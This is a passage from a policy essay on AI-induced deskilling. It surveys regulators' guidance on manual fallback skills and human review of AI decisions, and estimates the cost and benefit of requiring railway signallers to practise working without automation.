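The recency rules for pilots and reactor operators already set a legal minimum of practice. For AI, the most direct recent statement is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise operators to maintain these skills and to train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

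The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback, either manual operation or "traditional automation". An operator could therefore satisfy that part of the guidance with an older control program and no human skill. This may be safe, but a regulator who wants people to be able to take over would have to ask for that ability explicitly.

Other guidance covers practice in more detail. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, CISA and three other US agencies tell operators to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually" and to test their backup arrangements routinely. According to a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, CISA wants operators to rehearse switching to manual operation in exercises and drills as well as planning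 it on paper. The Australian guidance is also part of CI Fortify. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* notes that CISA cannot compel operators to take part in the programme. None of this guidance gives a minimum number of competent people or a pass rate.

In August 2025, the Reserve Bank of India published a framework for AI in finance that one of its committees had proposed. The committee recommended that banks extend their continuity plans to cover AI failures, with fallback mechanisms and periodic drills, according to Mondaq's *RBI's Move Toward Ethical and Responsible AI in Financial Sector*. The drills are meant to test the AI model's resilience, but a bank could also use them to test how well its staff work without AI, at little extra cost.

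European aviation regulators are considering the risk of deskilling more directly. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, with a second planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, include "risk of de-skilling" and "competency gap" in a guidance concept for assessing AI systems. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA also worried that people's knowledge and abilities would degrade. An assessment could lead to training requirements, but listing deskilling as a risk does not set a required level of skill.

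Many of the newest rules concern human review of AI decisions:

- Utah's draft law on clinical AI, from November 2026, defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).
- Colorado presumes that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that employers who dispute this need evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. The rules take effect in January 2027.
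- California has barred employers from letting AI alone discipline or fire workers, as Hale (2026), in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, reported.

These rules create work for skilled reviewers but do not maintain their skills. In September 2026 a committee of the British Parliament concluded that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view. They must also be able to form one. A doctor who can no longer diagnose without AI may have the time and authority to overrule it but no good basis for doing so. Testing reviewers without AI would provide useful evidence of whether their reviews were independent, and the results could supply the pass rate for a practitioner count.

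### What mandated practice would cost

The railway could also prevent the shortage by requiring about 230 idle signallers to practise regularly, which would raise each one's chance of passing from 36% to 90%. If one day a month were enough, this would take 2,760 working days a year, equal to about 12 or 13 full-time jobs. One day a month would be far too little if Park and colleagues' simulation is right.

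Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose a similar arrangement in *Intelligent AI Delegation* for AI agents that assign work to people. To maintain people's skills, the system would occasionally give them tasks that it would normally give to a machine. For junior staff, it would track their progress, choose tasks just beyond their current ability and gradually withdraw the AI's help. They describe the drawback as "minor inefficiencies" but do not estimate its size.

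The inefficiency is minor only if people are nearly as good as the software. Suppose each signaller handles 20 trains a day, so the 230 people would handle 55,200 trains a year while practising. If the software delays 1% of trains by mistake and people delay 3%, the practice causes about 1,100 extra delays a year. If people delay 21%, it causes about 11,000.

The benefit comes when the software fails. If each signaller works 20 days during a month-long failure, a shortage of 124 leaves 49,600 trains without a signaller. If leaving a train without a signaller does as much harm as delaying one, the practice is worth its extra delays when such failures happen more than once every 45 years. If people delay 21% of trains, failures would have to happen more than once every four and a half years. Refresher courses that closed the gap during the month would roughly halve the benefit. The calculation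 omits wages, but it also omits the greater harm of a cancelled train. For a hospital or a power grid, the harm of losing service could matter far more than the delays.

For a function that machines do much better, people should practise on cases where their mistakes have no effect. A signaller could choose a route before seeing the software's choice, and the railway would then use the software's. A doctor could examine a recorded colonoscopy in the same way. This takes time but doesn't lower the quality of service. It also demands more of people than watching an AI at work, which Tomašev and colleagues consider too passive a way to learn. But a signaller who knows that the choice won't count may never learn to make it under pressure.

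Employers may also be able to leave longer gaps between refresher courses for experienced staff. Stothard and Nicholson suggest a model in which each round of relearning strengthens the memory, so people forget more slowly afterwards. The evidence is still thin. They tested the model on memory data that covered seconds, and experienced army trainers shared the intuition.

Employers are unlikely to fund enough practice on their own, because a railway pays the full cost while passengers and other businesses bear much of the harm if nobody can run the trains. Companies that skip practice can also undercut those that don't. A legal minimum for the whole industry would remove that advantage and pass the cost to customers through slightly higher prices. For services that almost everyone depends on, the government could pay for a reserve, as it does for military reservists. Sahoo goes further and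 proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that prevent future harm, so that politicians could change them only by a supermajority. In Sahoo's simulations, milder measures such as ways to contest AI decisions delayed the loss of human capacity by 10 to 15 years but did not prevent it. That result supports protected budgets only to the extent that the simulations are reliable.

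Some functions do not justify the expense of a human backup. A second machine may be cheaper and better than several hundred people if it can take over and does not depend on the same supplier, network or AI model. Few offices, for example, would train staff to do their accounts by hand when they could use another computer. The case for a second machine is weaker where people might withdraw the first because they no longer trust AI, since another AI system would not reassure them. It is also weaker where people must judge the machine's work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to judge how well someone else has done it. The railway might therefore need fewer than 700 signallers who could run the trains by hand, but it would still need enough to tell when the software was sending a train the wrong way.
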